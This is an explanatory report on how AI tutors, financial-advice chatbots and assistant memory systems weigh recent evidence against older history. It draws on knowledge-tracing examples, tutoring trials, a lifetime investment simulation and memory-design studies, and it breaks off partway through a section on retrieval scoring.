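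Students' scores while they are studying also can't measure what they gain by continuing after they reach 100%. In a 1929 experiment, people who kept studying a list of words after they could recall all of it remembered more of it up to 28 days later.

These experiments compare ways of practising, so recent answers can still be informative. Among students who practise in the same way, those who get most questions right probably know more than those who get most of them wrong. But an assistant needs information about when and how a student practised to interpret their score.

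### One update of Bayesian knowledge tracing

Tutoring software has long used a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing to turn answers into an estimate of what a student knows. Corbett and Anderson introduced it in the 1990s. As *StudentSim* (2026) summarizes it, the method treats each skill as either mastered or not, and updates the probability of mastery after each attempt. It has four parameters:

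- prior, the probability that the student had mastered the skill before the first question
- learning, the probability that a student who hasn't mastered the skill does so at each attempt
- slip, the probability of a wrong answer despite mastery
- guess, the probability of a right answer without mastery

Suppose the current estimate of mastery is 0.90, slip is 0.10, guess is 0.20 and learning is 0.10, and the student then gets a question wrong. She may have mastered the skill and slipped, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, or she may not have mastered it and failed to guess the answer, at 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The probability that she has mastered the skill is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08) = 0.53. She may also have learned the skill from the attempt, which adds 0.10 × 0.47, so the new estimate is about 0.58.

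One wrong answer has lowered the estimate by 32 percentage points, which is correct if the four parameters are right. With these parameters, a student who hasn't mastered the skill is eight times as likely to answer wrongly as one who has. A fall from 90% to 60% after one mistake therefore doesn't show that an assistant is overreacting.

How far the estimate falls depends heavily on the slip parameter. For a careless student with a slip of 0.25, the same answer lowers the estimate only to 0.76. The estimate can also recover quickly. If the first student gets the next question right, her estimate rises from 0.58 to 0.87, and another right answer raises it to 0.97.

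The order of a student's answers should also affect the estimate of what the student knows. The later answer counts for more because the student may have learned the skill since the earlier one. If the estimate starts at 0.50, a wrong answer followed by a right one leaves it at 0.58, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.45. With the learning parameter at zero, both orders give 0.36. A tester who shuffles a student's answers therefore needs to number or date them, as with weighings.

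The basic model has no parameter for forgetting. Three right answers in a row raise an estimate from 0.30 to 0.98, and if the student answers nothing more, it will still be 0.98 after the summer holidays. Later versions add forgetting. A developer who uses the basic model should lower the estimate after a long break, or at least ask a few questions on the old topic before relying on the estimate.

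### Language models compared with a tracing model

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, tested whether a language model can do this job. They used about 450,000 answers from ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics, and had models predict whether each student's next answer would be right. They tested Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, as released and after fine-tuning it on other students' answers. For comparison, they trained a deep knowledge tracing model, a small neural network that learns from sequences of answers instead of using the four parameters.

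The main measure was the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model predicted a higher chance of success on a randomly chosen question that a student got right than on a randomly chosen question that a student got wrong. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

A score near 1 is unrealistic because slips and guesses are unpredictable. If half the students had mastered a skill and a forecaster knew exactly which ones, the slip and guess values in the example would still limit the AUC to about 0.85.

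| Model | AUC | Share of wrong answers predicted | Updates in the wrong direction | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 64% | 41% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 0.69 | 20% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 64% | 45% | 0.29 |

Fine-tuning closed a little over half of the gap in AUC. It took 198 hours on powerful hardware, while the tracing model trained in under a minute.

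An update goes in the wrong direction if the estimate falls after a right answer or rises after a wrong one. Half the updates from Llama as released went in the wrong direction, about as many as if they were unrelated to the answers. In one case, the fine-tuned version lowered its estimate to 50% after a student's second right answer in a row, then raised it to 85% after the third. But 41% of the tracing model's updates also went in the wrong direction, so this measure separates the models less clearly than the AUC does.

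The last column is the closest the study comes to measuring overreaction. The fine-tuned model's estimates moved almost three times as far per attempt as the tracing model's, yet its predictions were worse, so much of the extra movement was probably noise. This isn't necessarily recency bias, because an estimate that falls after a correct answer or rises after a wrong one isn't following the latest answer. Hooshyar and colleagues didn't separately measure how much the latest answer affected the estimates.

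A good AUC also doesn't guarantee good decisions. A model that overestimates every student's chances by ten points has the same AUC as one that gets them right. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) warns that models with similar predictive quality can still differ in which students they would advance to the next topic.

### Whether newer models do better

Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, and the prompts in that study included question numbers and skill names but not the questions themselves. Models still did poorly in later tests that included the question text. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested four larger open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Always predicting "correct" would have been right 51.3% of the time. The best model beat this by about five percentage points, and others by about one.

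The models mostly erred by overestimating students. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 85.4% of students' correct answers but only 12.6% of their incorrect ones. Llama 3 8B had the same tendency before fine-tuning. A tutor with this bias would miss struggling students rather than overreact to a mistake.

Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, ran a similar comparison for Eedi, a company that has its own learning platform. Three tracing models predicted 72% to 73% of answers correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 66.5%, no better than a forecast based only on how often students get each question right, and GPT-4o mini reached 58.6%. A Llama model with one billion parameters reached 71% after fine-tuning. Training on students' answers therefore seems to matter more than model size.

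Neither team tested the leading proprietary models, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues allowed only a "yes" or "no", without written reasoning. Reasoning largely corrected the models' errors with coin flips, so it might help here too, but there is little evidence so far. Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, had a model reason about each student's record, and reports only that it ranked likely right answers above likely wrong ones better than chance.

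### Giving the tutor a running estimate

A language model can also write the replies while other software keeps track of mastery. Hooshyar and colleagues recommend this division, and describe an experiment by Borchers and Shou that suggests why AI tutors need it. Borchers and Shou removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's mistakes or the software's hint, from prompts based on 75 situations in real tutoring software. The replies of three language models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, changed noticeably only when the mistakes were missing. The models were reacting to the current error and made little use of the other information. This is directly relevant to recency bias, although the models are now old.

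*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) proposes a system whose reply to a wrong answer depends on its estimate of the student's mastery. If the estimate is low, the language model prompts the student to explain how she got the answer, and the system may send her back to an earlier topic. If the estimate is moderate, the model gives a short hint. With the parameters from the earlier example, one mistake lowers the estimate from 0.90 to 0.58 for one student and from 0.30 to 0.15 for another. The first student probably needs a hint, and the second probably needs to go back to the earlier topic.

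*IntelliCode* (2025) describes a tutor that gives recent answers an explicit weight. Its starting estimate is 60% of the student's overall success rate plus 40% of the recent one, with a small random term. A student with 80% overall and 40% recently would start at about 0.64. After each answer, the tutor moves its estimate only part of the way to the newly calculated value, as in exponential smoothing, so that the estimate fluctuates less. A developer can inspect and correct these weights, which is hard to do with a judgment made inside a language model. The weights still need to be checked against data, because a fixed 40% will be too high for some skills and too low for others.

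*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of AI tutors and found that only 20 modelled what the student knows. In 14 of those, the estimate influenced what the tutor did next.

A five-month trial suggests that choosing problems using a running estimate of a student's knowledge can help them learn. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) describes the trial, in which more than 700 high school students at ten schools had the same lectures, course material and AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while software used the running estimate to choose each problem for the other half. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam without AI, mostly because they spent more time and made more attempts. Because the trial compared the running estimate only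 with a fixed sequence, it can't show whether the estimate works better than a rule that uses only the last answer.

### Three right answers in a row

Many learning programs let students move on after a short run of right answers, regardless of earlier mistakes. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested one such rule with more than 6,000 students aged roughly 11 to 14 in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

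The students spent one class period practising mathematics on a platform called NUMI. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a version that required three right answers in a row before the next exercise. The others could move on any time after their first attempt. Independently of this, half the students had an AI tutor that gave hints and guided them through their mistakes, and the rest saw a worked solution after each mistake. About a week later, everyone took a short test on the topic they had practised and on one they hadn't.

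Among students without the AI tutor, the rule raised the share who got three answers right in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. Students under the rule answered 4.6 more questions on average, 1.2 of them correctly. But the rule on its own made almost no difference on the test a week later.

Luck may explain part of this. A student who has a 50% chance of getting each question right has a 12.5% chance of getting the first three right, but a 51% chance of getting three in a row somewhere in the first ten. Because the rule ends practice after a good run, the last three answers overstate what she has learned. Oreopoulos and colleagues also mention familiarity with similar questions and forgetting during the week, and their experiment can't separate these causes.

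Basic knowledge tracing would also have been overconfident. If three right answers raised the estimated probability that a student knew the skill from 0.30 to 0.98, it would predict an 89% chance of a correct answer on the next question, and the same chance a week later. Among students who had the rule and no AI tutor, 37.0% got the practised question from the first exercise right on the later test. The gap is very wide, though the comparison is loose because the 37.0% figure includes students who never completed a run of three.

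Combining the rule with the AI tutor looked more promising. After a mistake, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, though they took almost three minutes longer to reach a right answer. On the later test, 40.2% of them answered the practised question correctly, compared with 37.0% of students without the tutor. If the tutor had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time, so it is only weak evidence of a benefit.

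The trial shows that a run of recent successes is a poor sign of lasting knowledge. It doesn't show that a longer record would have been better, because no group used one to decide when to move on.

### When the assistant does the work

Practice answers can also mislead because they aren't entirely the student's own. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. It took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

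During practice, students scored 48% higher with the plain version and 127% higher with the hint-giving version than students without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version avoided most of this harm, but Oreopoulos and colleagues note that it produced no clear gain over practising without AI.

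Anyone judging by practice scores would have ranked the plain-AI group well above the students without AI, even though it had learned less. Recency bias doesn't explain this error, because the AI had helped with both earlier and recent answers. The students who used AI were also too optimistic about their own learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

Similar signs appear outside experiments. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Their odds of getting a word problem right, also relative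 to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised ones.

This isn't a randomized trial, and the estimate for supervised tests is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. Still, the opposite results with and without supervision are hard to explain except by AI use. For an assistant that tracks learning, a right answer given at home is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, which corresponds to a higher guess parameter in knowledge tracing.

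Restricting students' access to AI doesn't always help them learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text. One group could use an AI tutor throughout, another only after ten minutes of reading, and a third not at all. On a test without the text or the tutor, the group with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the group without AI and 0.21 above the group with restricted access, although the smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

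The difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the Turkish one. Students can have a chatbot solve a mathematics problem for them, but not take a later test on a text they have read. The Berlin test also came right after the study period, so it measured performance as Soderstrom and Bjork define it. Its results are relevant to how much help to give, but not to how well recent answers predict what students will remember.

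In the longest trial, students seldom used the AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those in the AI group used the practice site Khan Academy with its tutor Khanmigo, which coaches instead of giving answers. Their mathematics scores improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same gain that other research found for Khan Academy alone. This result offers little evidence about recency bias or about the effects of doing the work for students. The median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, so an assistant that relied only on chat messages to detect mistakes would have missed most of them.

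## Following financial advice over a lifetime

Chatbots have given financial advice for only a few years, so nobody has yet followed it from their first job to old age. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people doing so. Their results show which faults grow when someone follows similar advice every year. Some of these faults look like recency bias but have other causes.

### How the simulation works

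The researchers recruited 1,000 US adults online, of whom 952 gave usable answers. In three separate short messages to an AI tool, each person described their finances, asked how much to spend over the coming year, and asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. Fewer than half mentioned a dollar amount.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and live to 89 at most. Each simulated year has five steps:

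1. The program records the person's age, employment, income and savings.
2. It picks a random survey respondent in a similar situation, takes that respondent's messages, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replies in at most 200 words.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of asset: cash and bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold.
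5. The program carries out the advice, draws the year's investment returns and any change in job or pay, and starts the next year.

In one example, a simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses and investing 15–25% of gross pay, among other things. GPT-5 Mini turned this advice into spending $44,378, adding $5,400 to cash and bonds, and putting $12,445 into stock funds. A year later, the person had $43,310.

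GPT-5.2 has no access to its previous advice or the returns that followed. Only the person's current circumstances carry over from one year to the next, so the simulation can't test whether a model gives recent returns more weight than older ones.

### Savings and stocks

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with life-cycle theory, economists' standard account of how people should spread their spending over their lives. Under this theory, people should build up savings while working, hold a broad mix of stocks, and reduce the share of stocks later in life. The table shows averages for simulated people with jobs.

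| Age | Savings | Share in stocks, following the advice | Share in stocks, life-cycle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | $47,000 | 45% | 86% |
| 30–39 | $216,000 | 69% | 97% |
| 40–49 | $618,000 | 73% | 82% |
| 50–59 | $1,350,000 | 66% | 67% |
| 60–64 | $2,148,000 | 59% | 57% |

The advice compares well with what people do on their own. In every age group of the survey, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in savings, and a third of all respondents owned no stocks. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, and nearly all eventually owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds. Their share in stocks fell after about age 45, though less steeply than in the model. The share was low in their twenties because they built emergency funds first, which is a defensible choice.

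These people never buy a house or take out a loan, however, and they always follow the advice they are given. The results therefore show the effect of following the advice, which may differ a lot from the effect of receiving it.

### What repetition changes

The researchers also applied a single year's advice to each respondent's real finances. This raised the share of people who own stocks by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average share of savings in stocks by about 5 points. In the lifetime simulation, the share of savings in stocks was up to 40 points higher than respondents reported.

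Most of this difference comes from accumulation. One year's saving is small compared with what a 50-year-old already owns, while a simulated 50-year-old has followed the advice for 28 years and started with no earlier decisions to undo. The comparison doesn't show that asking more often leads to better results, and because the simulated people ask once a year, it can't show what happens when someone asks after every bad week in the market.

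Small differences between replies also add up. When the simulation used only messages from people who hadn't recently asked an AI tool about money, wealth at age 60 was 5.7% lower than with messages from people who had, mainly because GPT-5.2 advised the first group to save less. With messages from women rather than men, the average share in stocks was 2.9 percentage points lower and wealth at 60 was 4.1% lower.

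The advice also varies between replies to the same message. When the researchers ran the same message five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, which is more than the average effect of one year's advice.

### Spending that follows this year's income

The most serious fault appears after a job loss. Income falls by about half, and the recommended spending falls by about the same proportion, even when the person has plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending hardly falls, because people draw on their savings until they find work.

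Averages for people in their forties show how unnecessary the cut is. Those with jobs spend about $54,000 a year, while those without jobs spend about $21,500, although they have $488,000 in savings. Making up the difference for a year would use less than 7% of those savings.

A job loss should change a budget, but one year without work usually reduces lifetime income by much less than half, so cutting spending in proportion to the latest income is an overreaction. This may not be recency bias, because GPT-5.2 saw only the current year, and advice to save a fixed percentage of income automatically makes spending follow income. The messages also came from real unemployed people, some of whom may have described hardship that the simulated person, who had far more savings, didn't face.

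The translation step could also have caused the problem, because it sets spending equal to income when a reply mentions no amount for spending or saving. But the drop was nearly identical when the researchers gave GPT-5.2 all the figures and asked it for dollar amounts directly. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner with a structured prompt that listed the person's finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and told the model to act as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. The prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

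GPT-5.2 also relied on round numbers. In the main simulation, 31% of recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, a common rule of thumb. Saving 20% instead of 19% does little harm, but the withdrawal rule leaves many retirees spending less than they could afford. Their withdrawals also rise and fall with the market because the translation step applies the 4% to current savings, so a 20% fall in a retiree's portfolio reduces the withdrawal by 20%.

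### Why the portfolios drift

Suppose a woman has $100,000, with 60% in stocks and the rest in bonds. If stocks rise by 20% and bonds stay level, she will have $72,000 in stocks out of $112,000, or 64.3%, without having bought anything. This change is called passive drift. If 60% is still the right share for her, she should sell some stocks to return to it, which investors call rebalancing.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the actual change in each simulated person's share with the change that returns alone would have caused. A slope of 0 between the two means the advice restores the target every year, and a slope of 1 means it leaves existing holdings alone. Buying more of whatever had just risen would give a slope above 1. The slope for GPT-5.2 was close to 1. The researchers cite an estimate of 0.5 for real households, so people rebalance more than GPT-5.2 advised.

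The drift reflects inertia because GPT-5.2's advice was mostly about where to put new savings, with little about what people already owned. The model also couldn't have chased the simulated market's winners, because it wasn't given the returns. The translation step adds to the inertia by moving existing holdings only when the reply recommends it. However, the slope stayed close to 1 without that step, and even with the structured prompt, which included a direct question about whether to move money between accounts.

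Passive drift still leaves the last return's mark on the portfolio, but it leaves an equal mark for every earlier return. Each year multiplies the ratio of stocks to bonds by their relative growth:

new ratio = old ratio × (growth of stocks / growth of bonds)

In the example, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, which again means 64.3% is in stocks. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so if the woman neither adds nor withdraws money, a gain from ten years ago counts as much as an equal gain from last year. Recency bias would give last year's gain more weight.

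Drift can still be costly. If stocks grow by 10% a year and bonds by 2%, her share in stocks rises from 60% to 69% in five years, which leaves her more exposed to a crash than she intended. New savings correct this slowly. If she adds $10,000 after the first year and puts 60% of it in stocks, her share falls only from 64.3% to 63.9%. Complete information didn't stop the drift, so a developer would probably do better to calculate the gap from the target in code and give the model an explicit rule for closing it.

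Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra had the same faults. GPT-5.2 was run with little reasoning to approximate an ordinary ChatGPT reply, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

### When one answer decides the portfolio

An adviser should consider a client's age, income, debts and plans together. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models do this. They invented 1,000 client profiles in which these characteristics varied almost independently, and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the profiles, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions.

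The client's stated risk tolerance influenced the models' stock recommendations more than any other characteristic. It made up 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or a few. Requiring the models to search the web reduced the share to 81% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-5.4, but raised it from 54% to 63% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

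There is no agreed correct weight for stated risk tolerance, but it should matter a great deal when someone chooses how much to hold in stocks. Ross and Lo argue only that it shouldn't displace consideration of a client's ability to bear losses, which depends on income, savings and the time until the money is needed. The falling share of stocks in the lifetime simulation doesn't refute them, because the messages used in the simulation came from people close in age to the simulated person. The decline may therefore partly reflect what older people write.

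Heuristic collapse can also make advice depend indirectly on recent events. Ross and Lo note that investors overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. A client might call himself "aggressive" after a good year and "conservative" after a crash, and a model that relies mainly on this label would recommend buying when prices are high and selling when they are low. The client's actual preference probably changes slowly, so the model gives too much weight to one noisy answer. An assistant could ask about risk tolerance at several different times and base its advice on the average.

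### Does extrapolation carry over from forecasts to advice?

Language models can give the latest returns too much weight when they forecast stocks. Gao and colleagues found this in an open model, and Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) found it in GPT-4o in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* This doesn't show that models do the same when someone asks what to do with their savings, since a model that always recommends an emergency fund and a stock index fund may never use a forecast. Bini and colleagues gave models both forecasting and investment tasks, but they used the forecasts to study beliefs and the investment tasks to study preferences, not to test whether a bias in forecasts carries over to advice.

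*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) seems to answer the question most directly, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. The study asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. It reports "trend chasing" because the models put up to 28% of the money into three of the most heavily traded assets of the previous three months, compared with 9% in a global stock fund. But this measures trading volume, and a heavily traded stock may have risen or fallen. The prompts also contained no market data, and a model that simply named famous companies would get the same result.

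A better test would compare advice given after different recent returns. *ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the design. It ran simulated investors through the Chinese fund market from 2021 to 2026, with and without an AI adviser, and reported results separately for falling, flat and rising periods. Three leading models scored about 64 for investment results and risk control, slightly below the 65 of a fixed set of personalized rules, although the models' advice itself got much higher ratings. However, the simulated investors were also language models, so if they bought after a rise, the cause could be the investor rather than the adviser. Every run also used the same market history, so the study can't isolate the effect of the latest return.

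To test whether a model that extrapolates recent returns in its forecasts also does so in its advice, a tester could give it a user's current holdings and the past 12 months of stock returns. Two versions of the prompt would differ only in the last month's return, +8% or −8%, with the same current balances in both. In separate conversations, the tester would ask for a forecast of next month's return and for ordinary advice on how much to hold in stocks. One month's return is a very weak predictor of the next, so neither answer should change much between versions. If both the forecast and the recommended stock holding are higher after the good month, the model extrapolates in its advice too. If only the forecast is higher, the extrapolation doesn't carry over to advice, at least for that kind of question.

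Such a test would need about 165 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in the recommended share, assuming the 6.5-point variation that Choukhmane and colleagues measured. The tester should also repeat it with web search, because the model may then find recent market news that the user never mentioned. A lifetime version could add each year's return to the messages in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues. If the slope then rose clearly above 1, the model would be recommending purchases of recent winners as well as letting the portfolio drift.

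## Designing memory that keeps the history of a slow process

In the lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 saw only a person's current finances, so it could not misjudge their financial history. Most real assistants keep some record of earlier sessions, and the form of that record limits what they can say about a trend.

Suppose a man weighs himself every day, and his weekly averages over eight weeks are 84.0, 83.7, 83.5, 83.1, 82.9, 82.6, 82.4 and 82.1 kg. A straight line fitted to them falls by 0.27 kg a week. The next morning the scale shows 83.4 kg, and he asks his assistant whether his diet is still working. The line predicts about 81.9 kg for that morning, so the reading is 1.5 kg above it. The table shows what information five kinds of memory could give the model, and how it could then answer.

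| Memory | What the model receives | What it can say |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message from the eight weeks | Anything from "you are still losing weight" to "you have regained two thirds of what you lost" |
| Rolling summary | "Started at 84.0 kg, now 83.4 kg" | "You have lost 0.6 kg in eight weeks" |
| Overwritten fact | "Weight: 83.4 kg" | "You weigh 83.4 kg" |
| Dated history | Eight weekly averages and one single weighing, with dates | "Your average fell every week, and today's weighing is higher" |
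| Computed estimate | "About 82.1 kg, falling by 0.25 kg a week" | "You are probably still losing about a quarter of a kilo a week" |

### The full transcript

A system that keeps a full transcript puts every earlier message back into the context window. The model has all nine readings and could calculate the trend. But no rule fixes how much weight it gives the latest one, so that reading's position and the user's worry can both affect the answer.

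Full transcripts nevertheless do well in tests. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) simulated nine weeks of chats and emails for six users and compared several kinds of memory. With the full transcript, a model correctly answered 160 of 162 questions about the earliest weeks. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of medical conversations for each of 20 patients. On questions about a patient's latest state or how it had changed, accuracy was 77% with the full transcript and 69% with the best of the 12 other designs. When the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations, the transcript's score fell to 66%, about the same as a simple text search.

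### Outdated values that return

A model can use outdated information even when it has the whole history. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues in which a user changed a preference, such as a diet or a learning style, and asked for the current one. If the user mentioned the old preference again shortly before the question, the model answered with it in 75.5% to 94.5% of cases. Without that mention, the model gave the old preference in about 16% of cases.

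The answer is out of date partly because of recency in the text, since the old value was the last one the user mentioned. The wording also contributed, because a reader could take the repeated mention as a return to the old preference. In a follow-up, the user stated clearly that the old value no longer applied. Moving this statement closer to the question still raised Qwen's error rate from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o made no such errors.

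Stronger models fail when the updates are more complicated. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 places, and asked what was in one of the places at the end. Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 18, although nine of Opus's replies ran out of space. When the researchers supplied the final state instead of the log, both models answered all 40 correctly.

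The small models still encoded the current value. When Qwen gave an old one, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity assigned the current value an average probability of 85%. Guo and colleagues explain the error with a simplified one-layer model that copies a value with a probability equal to the attention it receives. If the current value and *k* old ones receive equal attention, it copies the current one with probability 1/(*k* + 1), which is 11% with eight old values.

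Repeating the current value just before the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 38% to 88%. This remedy suits facts with one current value, such as the man's target weight, but not his weighings, which matter as a series.

### The rolling summary

With a rolling summary, a language model rewrites a short text after each session, and the system includes that text in every later prompt. The latest reading enters the summary directly, while older ones remain only if the previous version included them. Each rewrite therefore sets how much weight the latest reading has relative to older ones, without anyone having chosen that weight.

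In Spencer's test, a size-limited summary supported correct answers to 96% of questions about the earliest weeks when the history was three weeks long, but only 72% when it was nine weeks long. Accuracy did not fall with the full transcript, so the drop came from removing old material rather than from the length of the history. If the man's summary loses the 84.0 kg figure and keeps "was 82.1 kg, now 83.4 kg", his successful diet will look like a weight gain.

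Summaries can also favour whatever comes up most often. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on 15 months of simulated activity in 16 apps. One user had mentioned a liking for technical white papers in only one email. A system that repeatedly merges similar memories answered questions about this preference correctly in the first three quarters. By the fifth, a growing number of entries about workshops and cooking had crowded out the email, and the system described only a taste for hands-on learning. Developers can preserve a trend by requiring each new summary to copy certain fields unchanged from the previous one, such as the starting weight, its date and the weekly averages.

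### Overwriting old facts

An overwriting store keeps one value for each attribute and replaces it when a new one arrives. Mem0, a widely used memory system, originally worked partly this way. It extracted short facts from conversations and could update or delete those that conflicted with newer ones. Overwriting is right for a home address, but for body weight it amounts to a gain of 1, meaning that the latest reading becomes the whole estimate and earlier readings count for nothing.

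The timing of memory updates also matters. If the system updates the store only after replying, the model has 82.1 kg in memory and 83.4 kg in the message, so it can report a rise of 1.3 kg in a day. That is more alarming than today's weight alone and hardly more informative.

A memory store that overwrites old entries can also lose facts it should keep for life. In one of Spencer's tests, the system had wrongly filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, which new entries are meant to overwrite. When the user caught a cold, the record of the cold replaced the record of the allergy.

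### Keeping dates and old values

A dated history adds each new value without deleting the old one, and records when each applied. The memory system Zep stores facts with the periods in which they were valid. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that records when someone asserted a fact and when another fact replaced it. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) adds a memory for lasting states and reports accuracy gains of about 20% on questions that span several sessions.

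*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such designs on the hospital records of 91 patients, which covered almost six years on average. Some questions required combining values from different times, for example to identify a trend. Accuracy on these was 87% with Zep, 67% with the full transcript and 36% with Mem0. The comparison is rough, because there were only 46 such questions and some of the published percentages are impossible with 46 questions, which suggests that not every system answered the same set. The result also depends on the material. On two collections of clinical notes, the dated memory that Chan and colleagues built did worse than the full text, scoring 44% against 82% on one of them.

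Even with dates, the model can pick the wrong value. Outdated evidence caused 72% of Zep's errors. When asked for one patient's most recent blood-clotting time, Zep, Mem0 and the full-transcript system all returned 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same hospital stay, instead of the latest result of 38.6 seconds.

How the system presents old values also matters. In Spencer's test, a design that mentioned the previous value in the text of the new entry answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly, while a design with separate entries for each version answered 72. Spencer attributes the difference to the separate entries putting old values back in front of the model as if they were current. The gap is only seven questions, and Spencer, an independent researcher, has released a memory library built on the design that did best overall.

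Merging old and new statements seems riskier than storing them separately. In *DynamicMem*, all the systems handled changed preferences well while the history was short. After 15 months, two systems that merge related statements scored 39% and 47% on changed preferences, while two that store each statement separately scored 63% and 59%.

Today's weighing doesn't make last week's average wrong, so marking that average as "superseded" can mislead. If the search returns only valid facts, it will leave the average out, just as if it had been overwritten. A developer should store weighings as events, each true for its own date, and replace only facts such as a target weight or a prescription.

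Each entry should also record what kind of reading it is. If a program treats the single weighing of 83.4 kg as a ninth weekly average, the fitted loss falls from 0.27 to 0.165 kg a week, but it falls only to 0.25 if the program counts the weighing as one seventh of an average.

Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should write these entries. Spencer found that no language model produced dated event records unprompted. When a language model wrote the memory, even the better of two procedures distorted or missed about 15% of the facts. Questions about those facts were not answered correctly 24% of the time, compared with 2% for facts recorded properly.

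### An estimate from ordinary code

The remaining design keeps the dated readings in a database, calculates the trend in code and gives the model the result, as AskWearables does for wearable data. It is the only one of the five designs in which the developer decides how much the latest reading counts. With the gain of 0.12 for daily weighings, the code raises the estimate from 81.9 to 82.1 kg. Across the plausible gains of 0.1 to 0.4, the new estimate ranges from 82.1 to 82.5 kg.

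GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored perfectly when they received the final state, which supports this design, although that task involved tracking items rather than averaging noisy numbers. MedCache also uses code to check answers. If a medical guideline sets a numerical threshold, the program recalculates the decision from the patient's values and flags a wrong answer for another attempt.

A computed estimate is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong, so the code should accept events that the user reports, and the model should still receive the raw reading in case that reading warrants an alarm. In practice the designs work well together. A system can overwrite facts that have one current value, store readings as dated entries, and use code to compute trends.

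### Retrieval that favours recent memories

When a store holds more than fits in the prompt, the system has to choose what to retrieve. *Generative Agents* (2023), which placed characters run by a language model in a simulated town, introduced a scoring rule for this:

score = recency + importance + relevance

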